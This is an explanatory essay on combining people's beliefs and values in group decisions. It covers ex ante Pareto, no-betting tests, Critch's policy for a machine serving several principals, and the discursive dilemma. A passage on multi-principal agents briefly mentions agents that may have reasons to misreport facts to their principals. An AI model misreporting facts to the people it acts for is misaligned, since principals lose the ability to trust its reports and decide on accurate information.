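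| Interpretation of Felix's bets | Pooled credence in a wet summer | Average value of £100 if wet | Average value of £100 if dry | Value of the wet-summer policy | Value of the dry-summer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He needs money more in a drought | 0.70 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| He expects a drought | 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.75 | **0.96** | 0.79 |

The best policy for the group depends on the interpretation, though Felix's preferences are the same in both rows.

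Savage's method leads to the second interpretation, because it assumes that money has the same value in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *State-dependent utilities* that the probability the method yields depends on which outcomes we treat as constant in value. Suppose a bale of hay sells for £10 in a wet summer and £20 in a dry one, and a trader is indifferent between winning £100 if the summer is wet and winning £100 if it is dry. If we treat pounds as constant, her credence in a dry summer is one half. If we treat bales as constant, it is two thirds, because she would exchange a bale in a dry summer for no fewer than two in a wet one.

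Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If Felix pays a small penalty proportional to his Brier score, a mistake in a dry summer matters four times as much to him as an equal mistake in a wet one, so he does best by reporting 0.2 instead of his real credence of 0.5. The group could ask him what he would choose if his credence were different, but Mongin warns that people may not be able to make sense of such a question. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the answers are only words, so they are less reliable than choices. Brandl thinks it is reasonable to assume that values don't depend on the state when investors care only about an asset's final value, but not when people's health depends on the state.

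Ex ante aggregation avoids the problem here because it uses only the products of probability and utility. Averaging Nora's and Felix's expected utilities gives 0.70 for the wet-summer policy and 1.05 for the dry-summer policy under either interpretation of Felix's bets.

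## Should people's own beliefs govern decisions made for them?

Defenders of ex ante aggregation have moral reasons for it. They think a group that acts for its members should act on the beliefs those members hold, even if someone else has better ones.

### The case for following people's own beliefs

One reason to let people's own beliefs govern is consent. If everyone affected wants an act, a committee that refuses it can't tell any of them that, by their own beliefs, the refusal serves their aims. A committee that gets its authority from its members has little standing to refuse something they all want.

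Another reason is respect for people's judgement. Suppose Felix refuses an operation because he thinks it is riskier than his surgeon does. She could combine his wish for a long life with her own estimate of the risk, conclude that the operation is best for him, and operate. Most people would find this outrageous even if her estimate were better than his. She may show him evidence and argue with him, but the decision is his, and that seems to include judging how risky the operation is.

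People may also be responsible for what they believe. If Felix may keep his winnings when he backs a good forecast, perhaps he should also bear his losses when he backs a bad one. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) treats the extent of this responsibility as one of the two main issues in its theory.

Overriding people's beliefs is also dangerous. Choices about careers, marriage and religion all depend on beliefs that somebody thinks are false. An official who is allowed to set aside beliefs he considers mistaken can therefore set aside almost any choice, and he will be tempted to find a mistake whenever he dislikes the result.

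A planner who overrides people's beliefs needs other beliefs to put in their place. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, favour overriding some beliefs but concede that a planner often can't observe the true probabilities and finds it as hard as anyone else to tell good beliefs from bad ones.

Some economists would add that beliefs and tastes play the same part in explaining choices. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give two examples with identical mathematics. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap fruit. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the price of oil will be above $100 in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet. If probabilities are only numbers in a formula that fits people's choices, a planner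 has no more reason to object to the bet than to the swap.

Gilboa and colleagues think this view is coherent but reject it, because people ask experts about probabilities and criticise one another's probability estimates as unreasonable, but rarely treat a taste for apples this way.

### A bet and an insurance contract

Suppose Nora and Felix each have £125, and each one's utility is the square root of the pounds they have, so losing £100 hurts more than winning £100 helps. Nora's credence that August will be wet is 0.7, and Felix's is 0.3. Nora bets Felix £100 that it will be wet. Each expects to gain 0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £100 = £40, although the bet only moves money between them. Each one's expected utility is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 if they bet, and √125, or about 11.2, if they don't.

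Suppose instead that Nora sells ice cream and Felix sells umbrellas. A wet August will leave her with £25 and him with £225, and a dry one will do the reverse. They agree that whoever does better will pay the other £100.

| | Nora if wet | Felix if wet | Nora if dry | Felix if dry | Total utility, wet or dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, no bet | £125 | £125 | £125 | £125 | **22.4** |
| After the bet | £225 | £25 | £25 | £225 | 20 |
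| Stalls, no insurance | £25 | £225 | £225 | £25 | 20 |
| Stalls with insurance | £125 | £125 | £125 | £125 | **22.4** |

The insurance is the bet in reverse. By their own credences, each person expects a utility of 8 without it and 11.2 with it. Unlike the bet, it can appeal to both of them even if they share the same credence. If both gave a wet August an even chance, the insurance would raise each person's expected utility from 10 to 11.2, and both would gain at any shared credence between about 0.38 and 0.62.

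### The case for judging by outcomes

The ex ante Pareto principle requires the group to favour the bet as well as the insurance. If the group adds up expected utilities, it values the bet at 12 + 12 = 24, even though the total is certain to be 20. It gets 24 by assuming a 0.7 chance of rain when it counts Nora's gains and a 0.3 chance when it counts Felix's. But August will either be rainy or not, and in either case one of them will have £25.

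Different evidence doesn't easily explain such a bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite well-known theorems showing that rational people who started with the same probabilities wouldn't bet with each other merely because they had since learned different things. Each would take the other's eagerness to bet as a sign that the other might know something they didn't.

Consent also seems a weaker justification for the bet given what each person believes about the other. Felix agrees to it, but Nora thinks he is making a mistake that will cost him £40 on average, and he thinks the same about her. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare this to harm to third parties, which even libertarians think can justify restrictions, though one of the three objects to extending the idea this far.

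Hammond (1981), in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*, was among the early economists to distinguish efficiency judged by people's own beliefs from efficiency judged by outcomes. He worried about a planner who cares about equality but follows people's own beliefs. For example, Nora and Felix start with equal savings, and the planner lets them bet. Afterward one has nine times as much as the other, and the planner wants to take back some of the winnings. Hammond came to think that a planner whose plans are consistent over time has to judge by outcomes. A defender of the bet can reply that the planner should keep its word and leave the winner alone, but then the planner has to give up its concern for equality once the bet has made Nora and Felix unequal.

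In *Weighing goods*, the philosopher John Broome (1991) objects to the Pareto principle itself, calling it an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what individuals *prefer* with what is *good* overall. He thinks we should connect preferences with what ought to happen, as democracy does, or connect what is good for each person with what is good overall. Nora prefers the bet, but if she is wrong about the weather, it may be bad for her. Broome's distinction lets us say that two adults should be free to bet without saying that the bet makes things better. We can therefore still accept much of the argument from consent, but as an argument about who should decide.

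### A single belief under which everyone gains

Gilboa and colleagues try to separate betting from useful trade while changing the Pareto principle as little as possible. Call a person *involved* in a change from g to f unless they are indifferent between the results of f and g in every state. Then f *no-betting Pareto dominates* g if somebody is involved and

- everyone involved strictly prefers f to g by their own beliefs, and
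- there is a single probability function p₀ such that, for everyone involved, Σₛ p₀(s)uᵢ(f(s)) > Σₛ p₀(s)uᵢ(g(s)).

Nobody has to hold the belief p₀. The insurance passes with a p₀ of 0.5. The bet fails, as does any other bet that only moves money between people whose wealth is otherwise safe. Risk-averse or risk-neutral people give up safe wealth only if they expect to have more money on average. A bet can't raise everyone's average under one shared belief, because the total amount of money stays the same.

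The test doesn't require people to agree. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but he doesn't mind risk, so he supplies the money in return for half of the $10 million profit the start-up would make if it succeeded. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 90 percent.

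A regulator could apply the test without finding out what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a pension fund and an investment bank that must show the regulator a list of possible states, the payments in each, and one belief under which neither loses from the trade. The regulator would specify how much each party should dislike risk, and could forbid trades that no shared belief would justify.

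However, p₀ can be any belief, even an absurd one. Suppose Nora and Felix add a clause to their bet under which a rich friend will give them each £1,000 if it snows in August. Both are certain that it won't snow, but the bet now passes the test, because both would gain if snow were certain. Gilboa and colleagues accept that such additions can defeat their test, so the regulator has to choose carefully which states to list. They still allow beliefs that nobody holds because, if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be.

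The result also depends on where people start. Suppose Nora and Felix, the stallholders, start with no insurance and agree on a payment of £150 instead of £100. Nora then has £175 if August is wet and £75 if it is dry, and Felix has the reverse. Both prefer this to no insurance, and at even odds each would expect 10.9 instead of 10, so the contract passes. But if they first agree on £100 and later want to raise it to £150, the change fails, because it is a £50 bet between people whose wealth no longer depends on the weather. A regulator would allow them to reach the same position in one step but not in two. Once they are there, the test gives no reason to undo the extra £50, because both prefer to keep it.

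### Every mixture of the beliefs people hold

Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted but not which ones. They therefore ignore what people prefer by their own beliefs and compare arrangements under each *reasonable* belief. In their main version, these are all the weighted averages of the members' beliefs, which for Nora and Felix means every credence in a wet August from 0.3 to 0.7. There are two criteria:

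- **Belief-neutral superiority:** x is superior to y if a chosen weighted sum of people's expected utilities is at least as high for x as for y under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one.
- **Belief-neutral Pareto inefficiency:** y is inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would give someone a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one. The alternative may differ from one belief to another. If no reasonable belief has such an alternative, y is efficient.

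With equal weights, keeping the savings is better than the bet, and the £100 insurance contract is better than no insurance, because its total is 22.4 rather than 20 whatever the weather. The £150 contract, with a total of 21.9, is better than no insurance but worse than the £100 contract, whichever came first. So a regulator could forbid the extra £50, or cancel it after the event.

The first criterion depends on how the planner weights people. If Nora's utility had nine tenths of the weight, the bet would be better than no bet at a credence of 0.7 and worse at 0.3, so the criterion would not rank them. The second criterion does not depend on these weights. At a credence of 0.7, for example, Nora and Felix would both expect to do better than with the bet if she simply had £150 and he had £100. At 0.3, they would both expect to do better if she had £100 and he had £150. The bet is therefore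 inefficient, while keeping the savings is efficient.

Often neither criterion gives an answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural filling, and have to cut it open to find out. Replacing the pillow costs $50, so together they lose $50 whoever is right. But if one of them thinks the pillow is probably full of poison, destroying it may be worth more to the public than it costs. The bet then does good under his beliefs and harm under the other's. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues would have the planner leave people alone.

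They call their approach *collective paternalism*. It gives a planner no reason to stop one investor from putting all her savings into one company, because she isn't disagreeing with anyone in the group. The planner also has to rule out innocent explanations for a trade, such as insurance or the fun of betting. For example, people who buy shares in their own employer tend to lose money. They can't be hedging, since the shares add to the risk they already face, and if they had inside knowledge, we would expect them to profit.

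But the approach can override what everyone wants. Suppose 1,000 drivers all know that 20 of them will have an accident costing £5,000, but each is sure of not being one of them. Wearing a seat belt would prevent the damage, but each driver would pay £60 to avoid the nuisance. Nobody wears one, and the drivers lose £100,000 in total. Compulsory belts would cost them £60,000. If reasonable beliefs have to fit the agreed number of accidents, compulsion is better under every reasonable belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest a similar argument for making banks keep capital against losses.

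Felix could fairly complain that this treats drivers as the surgeon treated him, because each driver suffers the consequences of his own mistake. But the regulator has a better answer than the surgeon did, because each driver's own beliefs imply that the law is good for drivers as a whole, even though he thinks he is an exception.

Counting only weighted averages of people's beliefs as reasonable is also narrow if people have private evidence. A result can then hold under every weighted average and still be wrong, as happened with the broken lights in the hall. *Robust Social Planning* builds on Brunnermeier and colleagues' work and examines how a planner should choose among people's models of the world when she fears that the models are misspecified.

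### Keeping the beliefs that people share

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, accepts the search for a single belief that justifies a change but limits which beliefs a regulator may use. A change passes Qu's test if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs and there is at least one probability function under which none of them would expect to lose. That function must keep every probability on which all members of the group agree.

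Qu's example also involves a pillow. Alice and Bob agree there is a 10 percent chance that it contains goose down, in which case they will sell it and make $30 each. Otherwise, the loser of their bet pays $90 for the pillow and $10 to the winner.

| | Goose down | Feather | Polyester | Expected gain by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's credence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Alice's gain | $30 | −$100 | $10 | **$1** |
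| Bob's credence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Bob's gain | $30 | $10 | −$100 | **$1** |

The bet passes Gilboa and colleagues' test, because Nora and Felix would both gain if goose down were likely enough. It fails Qu's test, which requires goose down to keep its probability of 0.1, because at that probability the two together expect to lose $75. Qu's test would also block the clause about snow in August, to which both give zero probability.

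Qu argues that the usual reason for overriding people's beliefs is that they conflict, so this reason doesn't apply where people agree. But the test requires exact agreement. If Bob's credences were 0.11 for goose down, 0.79 for feather and 0.10 for polyester, he would still want the bet, but he and Alice would no longer agree about goose down, and the bet would pass the test. As Qu admits, a regulator would also have to find out what people believe. People could then evade the test by reporting slightly different credences.

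Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change no matter whose beliefs are used. This would block even the insurance between Nora and Felix. By Nora's credence of 0.7, Felix's umbrellas are likely to sell well, so his expected utility is 12 without insurance and only 11.2 with it. Qu warns that tests this demanding could discourage useful economic activity.

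| Test | Does the bet pass? | Does the insurance pass? | What could a regulator forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | Yes | Yes | Nothing that everyone involved wants |
| Gilboa and colleagues | No | Yes | Trades that no single belief would justify |
| Qu | No | Yes | Trades that only a belief contradicting shared probabilities would justify, as well |
| Brunnermeier and colleagues, equal weights | No | Yes | Anything that is worse in total under every mixture of beliefs, including existing bets |
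| Gayer and colleagues | No | No | Trades from which someone would lose by anyone's beliefs |

In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities. Suppose Nora and Felix cared only about the average amount of money they would get, thought the chance of a wet August could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and judged each option by its worst case. Insurance would raise each person's worst case from £85 to £125. But no single probability would make both expect more money, so a regulator using the original test would forbid a contract that they both have good reason to want.

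### Allowing a bet and placing one for somebody else

The argument from consent is strongest when people risk their own money. Gilboa and colleagues accept that someone could argue that such people should be free to act on their own beliefs, as they are on their own tastes, though they disagree with that argument. They don't see how anyone could argue the same for a fund that manages other people's savings. Its members haven't chosen the beliefs it trades on, and a manager could justify almost any gamble by adopting an optimistic enough forecast.

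Acting for people who disagree is harder still. Suppose a treasurer holds Nora's and Felix's savings and knows that both would like to bet on August. If they tell her to place the bet, she may have to respect their decision even though she thinks it foolish. If they haven't told her to, she has no good reason to place a bet that is sure to leave one of them with £25. She would have good reason to arrange the insurance, because she could use the same forecast to defend it to both of them.

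## What should a machine do for principals who hold different beliefs?

A machine that acts for two parties may have to follow a plan they agreed on before they switched it on, without asking them again what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied how such a plan should work when the two disagree about both facts and values. They might be a couple buying a household robot, or two nations that could build a powerful AI system together instead of racing to build one each. Later papers call them *principals*, the parties an agent acts for.

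The principals choose a *policy*, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. Each principal has a utility function and their own beliefs about what the machine will observe and what its acts will lead to. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if there is no other policy that both would prefer when each judges by their own beliefs before the machine starts. This is the ex ante Pareto principle applied to whole policies instead of single acts. Critch assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and that neither wants to revise their own beliefs further.

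### Betting on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

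A robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can't carry it out. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Whatever colour the robot sees, giving Alice the cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20. The robot therefore always splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, always gives it to Alice if r is higher, and always gives it to Bob if r is lower. At exactly two thirds, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice are worth the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Bob would never get more than half. Pooling their beliefs first would not help, because neither person's utility depends on the colour.

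In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare this to a bet on trivia. Michael Jackson's year of birth affects none of Alice's or Bob's plans, but if they bet $100 on it, whoever holds the money has to look it up.

### How the priorities change

Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

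w₁ · P₁(o) · EU₁(a | o) + w₂ · P₂(o) · EU₂(a | o)

Here *o* is everything the machine has observed so far, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that principal *i* gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. EUᵢ(a | o) is principal *i*'s expected utility from act *a*, using that principal's own beliefs after updating on *o*. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

When a machine makes one observation and then acts once, any Pareto-optimal policy for its two principals maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂. The principals could agree to choose between policies by lottery, so if they can reach two pairs of expected utilities, they can also reach any mixture of the two. On a graph, the pairs they can reach therefore form a shape without dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the shape's outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without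 cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights w₁ and w₂.

Each principal's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, so the machine has to maximise

Σₒ [w₁ · P₁(o) · EU₁(aₒ | o) + w₂ · P₂(o) · EU₂(aₒ | o)]

where aₒ is the act it chooses after observing o. Its choice after seeing red doesn't limit its choice after seeing green, so it can maximise each bracket separately, as the theorem requires. If the machine makes more observations, each principal's probabilities for them multiply.

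Only the ratio between the two weights matters, so we can rescale them to sum to one after each observation. A principal's current *priority* is then

wᵢPᵢ(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o))

Suppose Alice's credence in red is still 0.9 but Bob's is 0.3, and they start with weights of 0.5 each. If the robot sees red, multiplying each weight by that person's credence in red gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the priorities become 0.75 and 0.25. Giving Alice the cake is now worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, compared with 20 for splitting it. If the robot sees green, the priorities become 0.125 and 0.875, and Bob gets the cake.

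| Policy | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total utility, red or green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities change | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | **27** | **21** | 30 |
| Fixed equal weights, pooled beliefs | They split it | They split it | 20 | 20 | **40** |

This is the same calculation as Raiffa's formula for updating a linear pool. But Raiffa's formula changes only how much a person's beliefs count, so a group that used it and kept equal weights for utilities would still split the cake. Under Critch's policy, the better forecaster also gets more of what they want. If the principals have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the priorities never change and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

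The machine behaves like a single person who is sure that one principal is right about both the world and what is valuable, but doesn't know which principal. To such a person, seeing red is evidence that Alice's utility function is correct. Critch calls this connection between facts and values a fiction, but suggests that something similar may happen when people feel they have discovered a moral truth by observing the world.

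### Small differences over a long time

Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice expects her priority to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. Bob expects the same average for his own priority, based on his own beliefs. Each expects to gain influence while the other loses it, and a machine that runs for years would settle such a bet with every observation.

Over time, the principal with the better logarithmic score gains priority, even if the difference in skill is slight. Suppose an event happens in 550 of 1,000 observations, and Alice gave it a probability of 0.55 each time while Bob gave it 0.50. The ratio of Alice's priority to Bob's grows by a factor of about 150, so if they started equal, Bob is left with less than 1 percent of the total. If Bob had ever given zero probability to something that happened, he would have permanently lost all his priority.

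The observations may also be unrelated to what the principals care about. If two nations shared a machine, the one that predicted the weather better could gain control over how the machine distributed medicine. A committee can avoid this by using separate weights for beliefs and values, but Critch's policy uses one set for both.

### Why the loser may want to leave

Both principals accept the bet on the cake because they expect 27 and 21 from it, and only 20 each from splitting the cake. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be better for everyone than the obvious alternative. If half a cake were worth 22, equal starting weights would still lead to the bet, and Bob would prefer an even split. A policy that ignored Bob would also be Pareto optimal. The principals therefore have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare the result with what they could get without a deal.

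If the robot sees red, Bob gets nothing. This wouldn't mean his forecast was bad, since he gave red a 30 percent chance, but he would now gain by stopping the robot and demanding half the cake. Critch and Russell say that contracts like this could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. They leave cases where the principals keep some control over the machine to later work.

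*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the policy in a small simulation. An agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake with two goals. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that one move in five goes wrong.

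When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move favoured the first principal's beliefs by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes, which raised the ratio of the first principal's priority to the second's about sixfold, the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, its first move went wrong, which the first principal had thought impossible. That principal's priority fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

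Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position under the losing principal's beliefs, to estimate how that principal would judge the agent's prospects. On firm ice, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, while on slippery ice the first principal's expectations collapsed after a single move. A real partner might pull out at either point.

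The test shows that a program can carry out the policy, but it gives little evidence of how people would react to it. The agent could see the whole grid and already had an exact description of both principals' beliefs and goals. One referee for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome. Another objected that the agent wasn't doing reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because it planned its route from models it already had.

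### Should a designer honour the bet?

A designer could refuse to build a machine that settles such bets. Like Nora and Felix's bet on August, the bet on the cake lowers total utility whatever happens, from 40 to 30. It also fails the no-betting test, because there is no shared belief under which both would gain: red and green would each need a chance above two thirds.

Critch doesn't recommend the policy either. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2020), he called the theorem partly a negative result and said the policy could lead to bad outcomes. He thought that if the research did harm, it would probably be because somebody simply ran the formula, and people agreed to a plan that looked excellent to all of them but badly hurt those whose beliefs were wrong. Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward people who know more and seem fairly stable. Critch replied that markets have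 provoked revolts such as Occupy Wall Street, partly because they concentrate resources in institutions that are good at prediction.

The best argument for honouring the bet is that people might not cooperate without it. If Alice expects 24 from building her own machine and Bob expects 15 from building his, Alice would refuse an even split. A lottery that gave her the whole cake 40 percent of the time and otherwise split it evenly would raise her expected utility to 24, but it would lower Bob's to 12, so he would refuse. The bet offers Alice 27 and Bob 21, so both would cooperate. Critch's main worry is an arms race, in which nations that can't agree on a shared system build separate ones with too little time to make them safe. Avoiding that could justify an unfair division later.

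But this argument applies only when no fairer plan would keep everyone cooperating. If Alice and Bob each expected 10 from going alone, they would accept the even split, and the designer could refuse the bet without losing their cooperation. The principals' estimates of what they could get alone may also rest on conflicting beliefs, for example if each of two nations thinks it would win the race.

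The designer also has less reason to object if the cake can't be divided. One person will then get 30 and the other nothing under any policy, so betting doesn't lower the total. The robot could toss a coin instead, but each person would then expect only 15.

The principals may do better to reduce their disagreement before the machine starts. Critch hopes people will design ways for them to share information, perhaps with one trading some priority for the other's information. He told Filan that when a disagreement seems to persist, more conversation always turns up some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If Alice and Bob reached the same credence in red, they would have nothing to bet on and the robot would split the cake.

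A designer who rejects such bets shouldn't reject every commitment made in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on *shared* uncertainty. These deals would be lost if people followed the common view that they should put off lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after a possible intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress. Nora and Felix's insurance against a wet or dry August is one such deal. Once they know the weather, the one who has done well no longer wants to pay. A machine that let the loser renegotiate after every observation would therefore prevent useful insurance as well as harmful bets.

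### Honest reports and many principals

Critch's policy needs to know what the principals believe, and Critch rightly listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems. One NeurIPS referee thought the policy would discourage cheating, because principals gain priority by supplying a model that predicts well, but Bob can gain by lying about the cake. Suppose he says his credence in red is 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the robot sees red, Alice's priority rises only to 0.64. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 19.3, which is less than an even split, so the robot splits it. If the robot sees green, Bob still gets everything. By his real beliefs, the lie raises his expected utility from 21 to 27. Alice's falls from 27 to 18, which is less than she would get if the cake were always split evenly.

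*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) makes progress on the corresponding problem for values. In its model, people first do some work for their own benefit, which reveals what they want, and a robot then acts to increase the sum of everyone's payoffs. The paper describes a method under which nobody gains by disguising their preferences, whatever the others do. Bob lied about his beliefs, so guarding against his lie would take a different method.

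In 2020, Critch told Filan that individual researchers had taken an interest in his theorem but that there had not been much follow-up work. Some recent papers on AI agents deal with related problems of consent, authority and loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a popular agent could have thousands or millions of principals, and that getting informed consent from them all would be highly impractical if not impossible. This is a serious problem for Critch's policy, because prior agreement is the main reason for letting it penalise people for their forecasts.

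*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) is about how agents that deal with other people on a principal's behalf, for example by disputing a bill over the phone, can stay loyal to that principal. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for cases where each principal has a separate agent and nobody has authority over all of them. The principals may have different goals and attitudes to risk, and their agents may have reasons to misreport the facts. Disputes are settled by mutual agreement, by an arbiter, or by an arbitration policy the principals chose beforehand. If that policy favoured whoever had made the better predictions, the principals would be placing the same kind of bet as Alice and Bob.

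## Should a group vote on the reasons or on the conclusion?

Courts and committees often vote yes or no instead of pooling probabilities and utilities, but they still have to choose whether to combine their members' reasons or their members' verdicts. In an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

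| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Under a *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results. Two of the three judges accept each premise, so the defendant is liable. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote directly on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Each judge's views are consistent, but a court that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself.

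Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, and legal scholars came to call it the *doctrinal paradox*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that it can arise in any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons. The general problem is now called the *discursive dilemma*.

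The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well oppose those cuts, and unless the party is willing to borrow, it must then overrule one of its three majorities.

### List and Pettit's theorem

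List and Pettit asked whether some procedure other than majority voting would avoid the problem. They considered groups that judge at least two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. They put three conditions on the procedure:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of judgements that rational members could hold.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the members' names makes no difference.
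- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no such procedure can guarantee rational group judgements. By "rational" they mean that, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation but not both, and that the group also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

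In the proof for the three judges, two accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept that there was both a contract and a breach, because it has rejected the claim that there was not. It must then accept that there was a contract, which it has also rejected.

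A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then always gives the judgements of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The group can give up anonymity by letting one person settle such conflicts, or systematicity by voting only on the premises. It can also leave some questions undecided.

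A group that gives priority to some propositions still has to choose which ones. For example, the court could accept the majority votes on the contract and on liability, and infer that there was no breach.

### Overruling everybody

The premise-based procedure can produce a verdict that every member rejects. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes a court that must award damages if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused harm as a result.

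| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the court votes on the premises, it awards damages even though all three judges think it shouldn't. Separate pooling also overruled unanimous preferences, but in that case people disagreed about both facts and values. These judges all want to apply the same law and disagree only about whether its conditions are met.

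A higher threshold solves the problem in this case. Suppose the court accepts a premise only if more than two thirds of the judges do. Then fewer than a third of the judges reject each premise it accepts. If the court accepts all three premises, the judges who reject at least one make up less than the whole court, so at least one judge accepts all three and favours damages. In a court of three, however, every premise would need a unanimous vote.

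For more complicated decisions, changing the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the village committee gives a free stall to any charity that meets at least two of four criteria: it is local, small, registered and short of money. Nora thinks an applicant is local and small, Felix thinks it is local and registered, and Ruth thinks it is local and short of money. All three would give it a stall, but the committee refuses if it requires two or three votes for each criterion, because only "local" has more than one. If one vote is enough, the committee will give a stall to a charity that Nora thinks is only local, Felix thinks is only small and Ruth thinks is only registered, although all three would refuse.

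Nehring proved that such conflicts are common. Suppose a decision depends on at least five premises, accepting another premise never turns a yes into a no, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient for a yes. Then every non-dictatorial rule that votes on each premise separately will overrule a unanimous verdict on the decision for some set of opinions. The theorem assumes that the rule follows unanimous votes on a premise and never rejects a premise because more people accept it.

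A group can avoid the conflict by considering the premises together. One such rule compares the consistent sets of judgements on the premises and the conclusion, and chooses the set whose least popular judgement has the most support. This can have awkward results, as Nehring shows with an example of seven judges. At first, four judges think the defendant was negligent, but only three think he had a duty to take care. The court finds that he was negligent but had no duty. Two judges then change their minds about the duty, giving it five votes. There are now majorities for both negligence and duty, but five judges still oppose damages, so the court has to overrule one of these majorities. It overrules the smallest and finds that the defendant was not negligent, even though nobody has changed their mind about negligence.

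### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

When a group overrules all its members, whether that matters may depend on whose interests are at stake. Nehring imagines two people who would share the profits of an investment. The investment pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 percent.

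| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second investor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Pooling each event, then multiplying | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** |

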